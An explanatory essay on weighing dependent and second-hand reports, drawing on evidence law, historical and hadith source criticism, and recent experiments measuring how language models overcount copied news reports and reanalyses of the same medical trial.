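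Excluding retold statements also encourages lawyers to bring the original speaker to court, and this reason for exclusion applies well to AI answers. A developer could similarly prevent a system from relying on a snippet when the full page is available. If the page isn't available, excluding the snippet would deprive the user of information, so Bentham's approach of using it but giving it less weight seems better.

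### AI output as evidence

Rule 801 covers only statements by a person, so it does not restrict AI output in court. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. No evidence rule squarely prevents this testimony, according to the abstract of his forthcoming article, which appears in Solum's (2026) post *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*.

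Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* describes how courts have treated machine output sometimes as hearsay, sometimes as physical evidence and sometimes as a method behind an expert's opinion. Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* groups machine output with statements by absent speakers and information from animals, because cross-examination can't expose the flaws in any of them.

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules responded by proposing Rule 707. The first version, which Law360 quotes, applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human. The party would have to meet the same standards that apply to expert testimony, which require sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule exempted the output of basic scientific instruments.

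The committee chose the rules on experts over the hearsay rules because, as Furman explains, the solution to hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This reason is strange because the hearsay rule still covers statements by dead witnesses, who can't be cross-examined either. A better reason is that Rule 801 limits hearsay to statements made by a person. Bellin would extend the definition to AI statements and use the existing exceptions to separate reliable output from unreliable output. One objection, in an analysis from Pace University, is that most exceptions assume a human speaker, and that being startled can't make an AI system more truthful. The objection works against the exceptions based on emotion or self-interest. It is weaker against Rules 803(6) and 807, under which a court could examine how a system normally performs.

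The public comment period ended in February 2026, after two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee's redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead and requires advance notice. Ordinarily, an expert would also have to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests. In the accompanying note, the committee suggests that judges consider what records a system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. An AI research system that does not log which document supplied each sentence would do badly on that point.

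On May 7, 2026, the advisory committee decided not to release this version for comment yet. The committee above it also took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* from LCJ, an advocacy group. Bellin's abstract treats the original proposal as dead, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules. Even if officials revive the rule, it could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

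Neither version of Rule 707 has a provision on second-hand claims. If a party offered an AI answer that repeated a newspaper's account of a hospital's statement about a trial, proof that the program summarizes accurately would cover only the summarizing. The reporter's and the hospital's statements would each still be a person's out-of-court statement.

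## How do historians and hadith scholars judge a chain of sources?

Historians can seldom question their witnesses, most of whom are dead, so they work out who passed a report to whom and what each person could have known. Muslim scholars of *hadith*, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did, had the same problem and also graded every person in a chain. In 2026 a researcher turned their method into a design for AI systems.

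### What could the author have known?

Langlois and Seignobos (1898), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, begin by asking who wrote a document, when and where. They think it absurd to look for a fact in the papers of someone who could not have known it. The name on a document is only a clue, since it can be forged. The forger Vrain-Lucas supplied signed letters from Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene to a collector who believed they were real. So the historian also examines the handwriting, the language and the events the author mentions. If an author knows of one event but not of a later one that he would surely have mentioned, he probably wrote between the two.

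The next step is to find the author's own sources. If a Parisian writing in 1890 copied a passage from a book of 1850, the 1850 author is responsible for that passage. The ninth-century chronicler Einhard borrowed passages from Suetonius, who wrote about Roman emperors some seven centuries earlier. A historian who missed this would take the borrowed passages as evidence about the ninth century.

Copying usually shows in shared mistakes, as in Simkin and Roychowdhury's argument from misprints, and in shared wording. Two people who independently describe a complicated event will not choose the same details and phrases.

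Langlois and Seignobos conclude that a second-hand account is worth as much as its source, and that details its author made up are worth nothing. If an AI system already has a hospital's report on a drug trial, a newspaper article that repeats the report's relapse figure adds no evidence that the drug works. The reporter's own interview with a patient might add some.

This kind of criticism can go too far, as when the scholar Hardouin decided that medieval monks had written the works of Virgil and Horace. Criticism also only removes bad evidence, because an authentic document can still be wrong.

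### Which copies can an editor ignore?

Editors of old texts apply the same idea to manuscripts. Suppose the original of a chronicle is lost and four copies survive, A to D:

```
Lost original
├── A (11th century)
│   ├── B (12th century)
│   └── C (13th century)
└── X (11th century, now lost)
    └── D (16th century)
```

Manuscripts A, B and C give a fleet 40 ships, and D gives it 14. The scribes of B and C had only A to copy from, so where they differ from A they have added mistakes. The editor therefore sets B and C aside and weighs A against D, instead of accepting 40 by a vote of three to one.

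The editor must first show that B came from A. The University of Helsinki's *Eliminatio codicum descriptorum* gives a test from the Italian scholar Sebastiano Timpanaro. If a scribe could have invented every difference between B and A, B may be A's "son". If B has a reading that no scribe could have guessed, its scribe had another source, so B is A's "brother" and the editor has to keep it. Sometimes the evidence is on the page itself, as in *Who Bears the Burden of Proof* (2025), which uses the state of the text in two passages to show that three manuscripts of a life of Pope Gregory I depend on one another.

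The age of a copy is a poor guide to its value. D is the youngest of the four but the only evidence of X, which may have been better than A. Giorgio Pasquali devoted a chapter of his history of textual transmission to this point, titled *Recentiores, non deteriores* (later, not worse). The University of Helsinki's *Recentiores non deteriores* cites a dialogue by Petrus Alfonsi that survives in more than 80 manuscripts. Two of the best are several centuries younger than the oldest.

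Both situations arise on the web. While a hospital's press release is still online, ten sites that reprint it are like B and C, and a search system can ignore them. If the hospital has since rewritten the release, a reprint posted last week may be the only record of the original wording, and a system that always preferred the earliest-dated page would discard it.

### How hadith critics graded people

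A hadith has two parts, its content and its *isnad*, which is the chain of named people who transmitted it. For example, Ayyub reported from Ibn Sirin, who reported from Abu Hurayra, who heard the Prophet say it. Forgery became a serious problem within a century of Muhammad's death in 632, as rival parties invented sayings to support their claims. According to *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism* (Brown, 2021), critics from the mid-eighth century on responded in three steps: they demanded a chain, graded the people in it, and looked for corroboration.

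Hadith critics graded each transmitter for honesty and accuracy, and in practice accuracy counted for much more. One transmitter was once so drunk that he had to ride home on a donkey with someone holding him up, but critics accepted his reports because he passed them on correctly. They did not excuse deliberate lying about hadith, however. They excluded al-Shadhakuni for altering reports, even though he may have had the best memory of his time.

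To measure accuracy, a critic collected everything a transmitter had attributed to a teacher and checked whether the teacher's other students reported the same things. Critics judged a transmitter reliable if his fellow students nearly always agreed with him. Melchert (2020), in *The Theory and Practice of Hadith Criticism in the Mid-Ninth Century*, confirms that biography mattered little. In a sample he describes of 200 entries from the biographical dictionary of al-Bukhari (d. 870), the most revered of the critics, only 6% evaluated the person's trustworthiness and none gave a date of birth.

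By the early tenth century the critics had a standard scale for grading transmitters, which Brown gives in eight levels. Reports from transmitters at the top could serve as proof in law. Reports from a "weak" transmitter could corroborate another report but not stand alone, and critics did not use a liar's reports at all. They also treated a report from an unknown person as unreliable. A transmitter counted as known only if two well-known people had reported from him.

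The grades were less objective than the scale makes them seem. Al-Bukhari thought most of 'Ata' al-Khurasani's reports were garbled, but al-Bukhari's student al-Tirmidhi called 'Ata' trustworthy and pointed out that leading scholars had relied on him.

### Broken chains and hidden sources

If two adjacent narrators in a chain never met, an unidentified person must have carried the report between them. Critics called such a chain broken and normally rejected it, however reliable the named narrators were. They therefore paid close attention to how each narrator described receiving the report. A narrator who said "I heard from" was claiming direct contact, while one who said "according to" might not be.

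Hadith scholars called skipping the intermediary *tadlis*. Brown gives the example of a student who leaves a dictation session to relieve himself and gets the reports he missed from a classmate. He later says "Teacher so-and-so said" without mentioning the classmate. An AI system does almost exactly the same thing when it reads a newspaper report about a trial and cites the trial itself.

Nearly every transmitter left out a source at some time, so critics looked at whom each one tended to omit rather than rejecting everyone who did it. Sufyan ibn 'Uyayna omitted only reliable people, so critics accepted his reports anyway. Ibn Ishaq often omitted weak transmitters, so they accepted his reports only when he specified that he had heard them directly. A developer with access to an AI system's logs could similarly check which sources it tends to omit, but a reader who sees only the answer can't.

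### Weak members, content and corroboration

*Nukhbat al-Fikr*, a primer by the fifteenth-century scholar Ibn Hajar, sets five conditions for a sound report. Every transmitter must be upright and accurate, the chain must be continuous, and the report must have no hidden defect and must not conflict with better reports, which would make it anomalous. A chain is only as good as its worst transmitter (the weakest-member rule), so one poor transmitter is enough to deny the report the top grade.

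Corroboration could make up for some weakness. Al-Tirmidhi graded a report "fair" if it had no suspected liar in its chain, was not anomalous, and came through more than one chain. But people could fake corroboration too. One man forged a notebook of sayings in praise of human reason, and three others in turn gave the sayings new chains, so a reader could find four sets of chains for sayings that the Prophet never uttered. Al-Bukhari was wary of apparent corroboration. When al-Tirmidhi mentioned that a scholar called Qatada had confirmed a report from 'Ata', al-Bukhari replied that Qatada had probably got it from 'Ata'.

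Later scholars openly judged a report's content as well as its chain, but earlier ones hardly ever admitted to judging content. Brown, in *How We Know Early Ḥadīth Critics Did Matn Criticism*, argues that the early critics did judge it but presented their objections as faults in the chain, because they did not want to concede to their rationalist opponents, the Mu'tazila, that reason should decide which reports to accept. Al-Bukhari, for example, rejected a prediction that the signs of the Last Day would come after the year 200 of the Islamic calendar, because the year had passed and they had not appeared. He listed the report in his entry on one of its transmitters, as evidence against the man.

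This is a sensible way to grade a transmitter, since someone who passes on impossible reports is probably careless or dishonest. But it means the grade is not always independent of the content. Anyone who later rejects one of those reports for both its implausible content and its bad transmitter may be counting one objection twice.

### Did people invent the chains?

Grading the members of a chain is pointless if the chain was invented. Görke, Motzki and Schoeler (2012) acknowledge in *First-Century Sources for the Life of Muhammad* that the surviving narrative sources for Muhammad's life date from at least 150 to 200 years after his death.

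Joseph Schacht made the most influential case for the invention of hadith reports in *The Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950). According to Motzki's *The Muṣannaf of ʿAbd al-Razzāq al-Ṣanʿānī*, Schacht dated reports by their content and used the chain only where it agreed with the date he had already reached. He also argued from silence, reasoning that a report did not yet exist if nobody cited it in a legal debate it would have settled. Notes from the University of Halle summarize his conclusion that chains grew backward, with later versions of a report claiming a higher authority than earlier ones.

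Schacht also noticed that the chains for a single report often meet at one person, the *common link*. For example, six ninth-century books might contain the same saying, with chains that run back through different people to a teacher who died in 742. From him, a single line of names leads back to the Prophet. Schacht considered the names later than the teacher real and the earlier ones fictitious. G. H. A. Juynboll developed this into a method of dating reports. According to Motzki's *Methods of Dating*, Juynboll thought the common link wrote the text himself and forged the earlier names.

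An honest teacher could produce the same pattern. If the saying passed from one person to the next until a teacher dictated it to a large class, the chains would still meet at him. The pattern shows where the report began to spread widely, but not whether the teacher made it up. The argument from silence is also weak, because few early sources survive and a missing report may have been in a lost book.

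Harald Motzki preferred to compare the chains with the wording. In *Methods of Dating Muslim Traditions* (2001), a summary of his inaugural lecture, he argues that versions with related chains often have related texts. If the three versions that are said to come through one student share a phrase that the other versions lack, that student probably did pass on the report. Someone who only invented the names would be unlikely to produce this match. The method can also show who added what, but it works forward from the common link and helps much less with the single line of names before him.

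Scholars still disagree about how many lines of transmission are enough. Görke and colleagues trace some stories about Muhammad to 'Urwa ibn al-Zubayr, a nephew of the Prophet's wife, because two people who claimed to have them from him tell similar versions. Shoemaker, in *In Search of ʿUrwa's Sīra*, objects that there are usually too few lines to support this. He accepts that stories often go back to al-Zuhri, one of the two, but not that they go back to 'Urwa. Görke and colleagues reply that Shoemaker himself treats the same two lines as enough in some cases. They also ask why forgers who used 'Urwa's name would have left him with no account of Muhammad's birth. This is a reasonable argument against systematic forgery, but not against an occasional false attribution. Specialists were still debating the method at a conference in January 2024, which Little (2024) attended.

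The common link matters for news as well. If ten newspapers credit a figure to a hospital but all took it from one agency story, the agency is the common link. The ten articles show that the agency published the figure, but the agency's story is the only evidence that it came from the hospital.

### A registry for AI systems

*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts the hadith method to systems in which AI models compile documents into a store of claims and answer questions from it. A "narrator" here is anything that originates, changes or passes on a claim, such as a textbook, a program that extracts text, a particular version of a model, or a person. Each claim has a list of its narrators.

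A registry grades each narrator as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. It grades each subject separately, because a model that is accurate about mechanics may be poor at optics. The grades change as audits find errors, and a new version of a model starts with no grade. But if a company alters a model without changing its version number, the old grade stays.

The worst narrator normally sets the grade for the chain, and a missing step limits the chain to "weak". A separate program, the content critic, compares the claim with what is already in the store. The two results determine what happens:

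| Chain | Content agrees | Content conflicts | Critic can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, all reliable | Serve | Human review | Serve with a caveat |
| Complete, some ungraded or middling | Serve with a caveat | Human review | Human review |
| Weak narrator or missing step | Hold and look for another chain | Quarantine | Human review |
| Rejected narrator | Quarantine | Quarantine | Quarantine |

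As in hadith criticism, independent chains can raise a grade only if at least one meets a minimum standard. In Raja's worked example, a system takes the formula for a photon's momentum, p = h/λ, from a physics textbook. The chain is complete but includes an ungraded model, and the store already contains another formula for momentum, p = mv. The claim goes to a human reviewer, who sees that both formulas are correct in their own areas and labels them accordingly.

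Hadith critics rejected an unknown transmitter's report, while Raja's design puts a chain with an ungraded narrator in the second row. The stricter rule would leave a new system with almost nothing to serve, because all of its narrators start ungraded. But the lenient rule lets a bad narrator avoid rejection until someone grades it.

### The test on 20,000 claims

Raja took 20,000 claims from two sets of physics textbooks and simulated their passage through two extraction programs and two models. Software corrupted some of the claims on the way by swapping digits, flipping signs or dropping the word "not". These four narrators had fault rates of 1%, 2%, 15% and 18%. Raja used 30% of the claims to set the registry's grades and tested it on the other 14,001.

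The system quarantined all 4,057 claims whose chains included a rejected narrator. This shows that the software follows its rule, but not that the rule is a good one. The rejected narrator was the model with the 15% fault rate. With either extraction program, roughly 70% to 84% of its claims would have stayed intact, so most of the quarantined claims were probably correct.

The registry recovered sensible grades for three of the four narrators. It never graded the fourth, an old extraction program whose 18% fault rate was the highest of the four. Raja attributes this to the program appearing too rarely in each subject to collect enough evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, in which Raja assigns the extraction programs at random with equal probability and lists this one among the largest sources of faults.

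With its standard settings, the system served at most 4.8% of the claims, even with a human-review budget of up to 50%. None of the served claims was corrupt, which may be partly because the experiment's simulated reviewer never makes a mistake. Looser settings raised the share served to 10.0%, but the registry then recovered at most one grade. Raja blames the content critic, which mostly compares words and returned no verdict on most claims. A confidence-based baseline served far more claims, about 15% to 16% of them corrupt, but Raja could not compare the two methods at the same share served. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether grading narrators works better than simpler methods.

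Raja's own bibliography contains a faulty citation. It places Motzki's article on 'Abd al-Razzaq in a 2005 issue of the journal *Arabica*, but a footnote in Motzki's *Methods of Dating* lists a different article of his in that issue, on overlapping pages.

### The weakest member or the product?

The weakest-member rule and the r^n formula can give very different answers for the same chain. Multiplying assumes that the steps fail independently. If they don't, the chance that every step is right can be higher or lower than the product, but it can never exceed the reliability of the weakest step. It also can't fall below one minus the sum of the error rates, or below zero. This gives a range for any chain:

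| Reliability of each step | Weakest member | Product | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.686 | 0.68 |
| Five steps at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.590 | 0.50 |
| Twenty steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.358 | 0 |

The choice hardly matters when one step is much worse than the others, as in the top row. Nvidia's AI-Q is close to this case because its merged summaries were far less reliable than its single-document snippets. In that situation, finding the bad step is more useful than any calculation.

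The weakest-member rule misleads when a chain has many imperfect steps, because it gives one step at 0.95 and twenty steps at 0.95 the same grade. Raja acknowledges that a claim that passes twice through the same lossy summarizer gets the same grade as one that passes through it once. Hadith collectors partly made up for this problem by valuing short chains, but that tempted people to forge them. Brown describes a suspiciously short chain, with only three people between the collector al-Tabarani and the Prophet, that was probably forged.

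Multiplying the reliability of each step gives too low a figure when the steps tend to fail on the same documents. Suppose five programs each handle 90% of documents correctly and all fail on the same 10%, the badly scanned ones. A claim then has a 90% chance of getting through all five intact, but multiplying gives 59%. Both methods also underestimate reliability if a later step goes back to the origin and corrects an earlier mistake.

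Multiplying also requires numbers, and few systems have good ones. Raja uses four grades because a decimal that nobody has measured looks more exact than it is. Grades can't be multiplied, but a system could report how many steps fell below "reliable", which would distinguish a chain with one doubtful step from a chain with ten.

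## When do several reports count as one?

Several reports count as one when their writers all took a claim from the same source without checking it. Examples are ten newspapers that share one agency story, and hadith chains that only look independent. Two hospitals that run separate drug trials provide two pieces of evidence. Many cases fall in between, such as a reporter who rewrites the agency's story but also interviews the doctors. Philosophers disagree about the exact rule, and three experiments from autumn 2026 tested how well language models apply it.

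### What a second believer adds

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and argues that even a thousand such followers add nothing to the evidence for the guru's opinion.

His argument compares how likely people are to agree if a claim is true with how likely they are to agree if it is false. Suppose the guru asserts 80% of the true claims put to him and 20% of the false ones. His assertion multiplies the odds of a claim by 4, so a claim that started at 50% rises to 80%. A follower's agreement then multiplies the odds by:

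P(follower agrees | guru asserts it, and it is true) / P(follower agrees | guru asserts it, and it is false)

A blind follower agrees with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the claim's probability stays at 80%. A follower who agrees 40% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, also leaves it at 80%. Goldman calls such a follower a *non-discriminating reflector*. A fully independent judge as good as the guru would raise the probability to 94%. Someone who agreed with 90% of the guru's true claims and 60% of his false ones would raise it to 86%.

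A second believer adds evidence only if he had some chance of noticing that the first was wrong. He may have reached the belief independently, as a second eyewitness or a separate experimenter does. Or he may have started from the first believer's reasons, thought of objections the first had missed, and found that those objections failed. Goldman doesn't think a layperson can assume either by default, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third expert.

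David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects this principle and gives a qualified defense of favoring the view that more people hold. (He is not the C. A. J. Coady who wrote *Testimony*.) Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his example of people who repeat a weather forecaster's prediction. These people may know little about the weather but a lot about which forecasters tend to be right, in which case their agreement is evidence that this forecaster is reliable.

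This seems correct, but it fits the formula above better than it first appears to. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or merely guessing. If the listener gave cold weather a 50% chance beforehand, the forecaster's prediction of cold raises that to 70%. Now suppose people repeat 80% of what good forecasters predict and 40% of what guessers predict. One person who repeats the prediction raises the figure to 77%. More people who have each checked the forecaster's record can raise it toward 90% but not above, because they can only establish that she is good. From the listener's point of view, these people are more likely to agree when the prediction is true, so they aren't non-discriminating reflectors.

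An editor's choice to reprint a Reuters story may be slight evidence that Reuters is reliable, but it isn't evidence that the reporter got this story right. If the editor automatically prints whatever the agency sends, the reprint is evidence of neither.

Jennifer Lackey, who devised the example of the creationist teacher, objected to the principle in 2013. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains her argument using students in a logic exam. Chad copies an answer from Beth. His answer adds something to hers if he first checked her working, or at least considered whether she was good at logic. If he copied blindly, it adds nothing, but Lackey thinks this is because blind copying is irrational and Chad is therefore not Beth's equal as a source. She therefore sees no need for a special rule about dependence.

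Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies and nobody is irrational. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people judge it by how the chickens strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies it. When Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the chance that it is male is about 50%, because the millions all rely on the same sign. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if it could have been predicted with certainty from the opinions already counted.

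This test also covers reports that were not copied from each other. If ten instances of one language model all make the same mistake, their agreement is no better evidence than one answer. The test also allows for degrees of dependence. Alves and Posselt describe two experts who base a belief on the same new book but each use their own training to assess it. Lackey treats their beliefs as only partly dependent on the book, so hearing from both experts is better than hearing from one.

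### The value of ten dependent reports

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler derived a formula for partial dependence between numerical estimates. It assumes that the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, that every report is equally accurate, and that each pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. Then k reports are worth this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The formula comes from averaging the reports. If each report's error has variance v, the error in the average of k reports has variance v × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k. For m independent reports, that variance would be v / m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

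| Reports | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |

Suppose ten hospitals measure how much a drug reduces pain, and all use the same badly designed questionnaire. The hospitals' individual errors tend to cancel out in the average, but the questionnaire's error remains because it affects every result. If half of the variance comes from the questionnaire, ρ is 0.5 and the ten results are worth 1.8 independent ones. Adding more hospitals would never bring the total above 2, because the formula can't exceed 1/ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly halves the value of ten reports.

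An AI system would have to estimate ρ from signs such as shared wording, agency credits or a common owner, because news articles don't include it. The formula is still useful as a reminder that reports can be partly dependent.

### How models count copies

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how often news outlets carry each other's text. The study compared five-word phrases from the first part of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, and matched 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection it came from, so many near-copies were missing.

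They then examined 150 of the linked pairs. In 52 pairs, both outlets used the same agency story, and in 40 they had the same owner. Another 22 pairs were syndicated pieces, 8 reproduced a press release, and one was an aggregator's copy. The other 27 were false matches between pages that shared boilerplate such as login notices. Removing boilerplate before the comparison eliminated nearly all the false matches and left the overall share at 18.9%.

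To see how models treat such copies, Metales and colleagues wrote 80 false claims about invented people and attributed the reports to invented outlets. The models therefore had almost nothing to go on except the reports. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small models that run on the researchers' own machines, and the two Gemini models are larger commercial ones. In some runs, a note explained that all the reports were reprints of one agency story. In others, a table listed the same original story beside each outlet, with no instruction. These are the shares of false claims that each model accepted:

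| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and note | Three copies and table | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 42% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 88% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 49% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

The mistake here is accepting a claim much more often when the same report appears three times instead of once. Accepting the claim is not in itself a mistake, since a report is some evidence, and the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. An editor's decision to reprint a story might justify a small rise in acceptance, but not Llama's rise from 6% to 71%. Llama switched from rejecting to accepting 52 of the 80 claims and never switched the other way. The rises for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant, though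 Flash's acceptance rate had almost no room to rise.

When phi4 could answer "unsure" as well as true or false, it accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies, so forcing the models to choose between true and false does not explain the result.

Llama's acceptance of a claim seems to have depended more on the number of outlets than on the number of reports. It accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Both small models accepted claims less often with ten copies than with three. With ten copies, Llama accepted 44% and phi4 accepted 50%. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% when three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports.

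The note had almost no effect on the two small models, where it was most needed, and too much effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pro accepted about 64% of the claims when given one report, and should have accepted about as many here if three reprints are worth one report. Instead it rejected them all, along with every true claim about an invented person that carried the note. When Metales and colleagues attached a similar note to three differently worded reports, Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. But adding a false note that three copies were independent did not raise its acceptance. Pro seems to have treated any mention of a shared source as a warning, which protects against lies but would also block true news that an agency reported first.

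This experiment used claims that the models could not check. Repetition also mattered when the models knew something about the subject, although it should matter less then. Three copies raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of false claims about known facts from 6% to 16%. Metales and colleagues also cite work in which repetition overturned models' preference for more reliable sources.

### Removing the copies first

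Since notes worked so unevenly, Metales and colleagues tried software that sorts incoming reports into groups of copies and shows the model only the earliest report from each group. They call each group a chain, but the software doesn't establish who copied whom, so it is not a provenance chain.

They tested this on a simulated month of news in which every lie had one original report and ten verbatim copies. Half of the true claims came from one group of reports and half from two or three groups. The table shows the share of claims that each model accepted when it saw all the reports and when it saw one per group:

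| Model | False claims, all reports | False claims, one per group | True claims, all reports | True claims, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Every model accepted fewer lies, and average acceptance of true claims never fell by more than 4.2 percentage points. Flash improved least because it already accepted claims on the basis of a single report. The models still accepted many lies, partly because the software recognized only 92% of lightly edited reprints. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92^10, or 57%, and a missed copy looks like a second source.

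When phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reworded 200 articles, the text matching linked none of the 600 new versions to their originals. Metales and colleagues therefore added a test based on names, numbers and quotations. A rewritten article usually keeps these, while a reporter who covers an event independently tends to bring in new ones. The test treats the later article as a copy if more than 60% of its names, numbers and quotations are already in the earlier one. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports.

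The test did much worse on ordinary journalism. Of 63 pairs of real articles that shared a source, it caught 17%, because a journalist who rewrites a press release usually adds some names and figures. Some of these additions may be original reporting, so such articles are often partly dependent rather than copies. But the test counts them as fully independent, which overstates the evidence. It is therefore better at detecting machine-reworded copies of one article than articles from several newsrooms that each rewrote the same press release.

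In the most realistic run, the researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and let both tests decide which were copies. These are the shares of lies that two models accepted before and after the copies were gone:

| How the lie spread | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% → 9% | 56% → 7% |
| Rewrites | 67% → 14% | 62% → 9% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% → 34% | 62% → 25% |
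| Two outlets that agreed to lie | 62% → 61% | 30% → 30% |

The first row makes the method look better than it is, because the same text matching was used to find those groups of reprints. The rows for rewrites don't have this problem. The method also lowered acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama. The drop was larger for Llama because repetition had made it more likely to accept true claims too, and removing the copies undid that.

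The method failed to catch two outlets that coordinated a lie without copying each other. By Barnett's test, their reports count as one, since anyone who knew about the agreement could have predicted the second report from the first. But the agreement is not in the text, so comparing the articles could not reveal it.

A system also can't replace the model's judgment with a simple count. In the simulated month, a rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims. In the run on real articles, requiring two separate groups to report a claim let in 99% of the coordinated lies and rejected half of the true claims because only one group had reported them.

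### Two papers from one trial

Medical papers are a harder case because two papers can come from one trial without sharing a sentence. STRIVE was a trial of erenumab, a drug that prevents migraines. Its researchers published the main results, and a later paper reanalyzed the same patients' data. ARISE was a separate trial that tested the drug on different patients. The reanalysis adds detail to the main STRIVE results, while ARISE adds evidence from a second trial.

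Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models apply this distinction. They gave GPT-5.5 evidence from the main STRIVE paper and asked which of the other two papers added independent evidence. It chose ARISE in all 10 calls, including five with the order swapped. In five separate calls that didn't include those answers, they gave it the STRIVE evidence plus the reanalysis and asked how well the combined evidence supported the claim. GPT-5.5 marked the reanalysis as independent corroboration in all five.

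The result was the same, 10 of 10 and then 5 of 5, for a set of papers on an asthma drug and another on drugs for kidney disease. GPT-5.5 correctly treated exact repeats as duplicates. It seems to have recognized a copy by its text but did not use what it could work out about the trial.

Part of this gap may come from a difference in the instructions. Those for choosing between papers define independent evidence and exclude secondary analyses of the same trial, but the plain instructions for judging the evidence together don't define it. GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent corroboration" to mean support from another publication, which is a reasonable reading. In the kidney example, it no longer made the mistake in any of the five calls once Krishna and colleagues stated the general rule, without telling it which papers shared a trial. This suggests that the model lacked the rule more than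 the ability to apply it. A developer would still have to supply the rule, since users rarely will.

The researchers also told models to group papers by trial before judging the evidence, using two new sets of papers, on early HIV treatment and on lung cancer. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 wrongly credited the same-trial paper in 4 of 5 calls on each set. With it, GPT-5.5 made the mistake in 0 of 5 calls on each set and still credited the independent trial every time. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, kept making the mistake in every call.

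Only five of the study's 14 medical topics isolate the question of shared trials, and only two of those test grouping. Repeating a call five times shows that the model is consistent on that input, but doesn't show that it would do the same on other trials. The grouped prompts also listed each paper's trial number, which a system reading ordinary web pages would often have to find itself.

Whether two papers count as one also depends on the claim. Suppose a later paper follows a trial's patients for five more years. It adds almost nothing to the original paper's evidence that the drug worked in the first year, but it may be the only source on the sixth year. A system that deleted the second paper from each trial would lose the sixth-year evidence.

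### Telling a model to count each source once

A common instruction is to count each source once and ignore anything more from it. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this instruction on artificial puzzles whose correct answers can be calculated exactly.

Each puzzle has a hidden fact that is either yes or no, and the model is told how likely yes is before any reports. Two sources issue three reports each. A source forms a view, which may be wrong, and each of its reports passes on that view with some chance of reversing it. The researchers varied the dependence, meaning the correlation between errors in two reports from the same source, and adjusted the two kinds of error so that any single report still had a 65% chance of being right.

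At a dependence of 0, the source is always right and all the errors come from the individual reports. The reports are then independent evidence even if they carry one name, as when an agency sends three reporters who each work alone. At a dependence of 1, the reports never alter the source's view, so the second and third are verbatim copies. At 0.3, the source is right about 75% of the time and each report reverses the source's view about 20% of the time. These reports are partly dependent because they share only some of their errors.

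The table shows what each further report from one source is worth if it agrees with the earlier ones, where 1 is the value of an independent report. The last column gives the correct probability of yes if it started at 50% and all six reports say yes:

| Dependence | Second report | Third report | All three together | Correct probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 98% |
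| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 83% |
| 1 (verbatim copies) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 78% |

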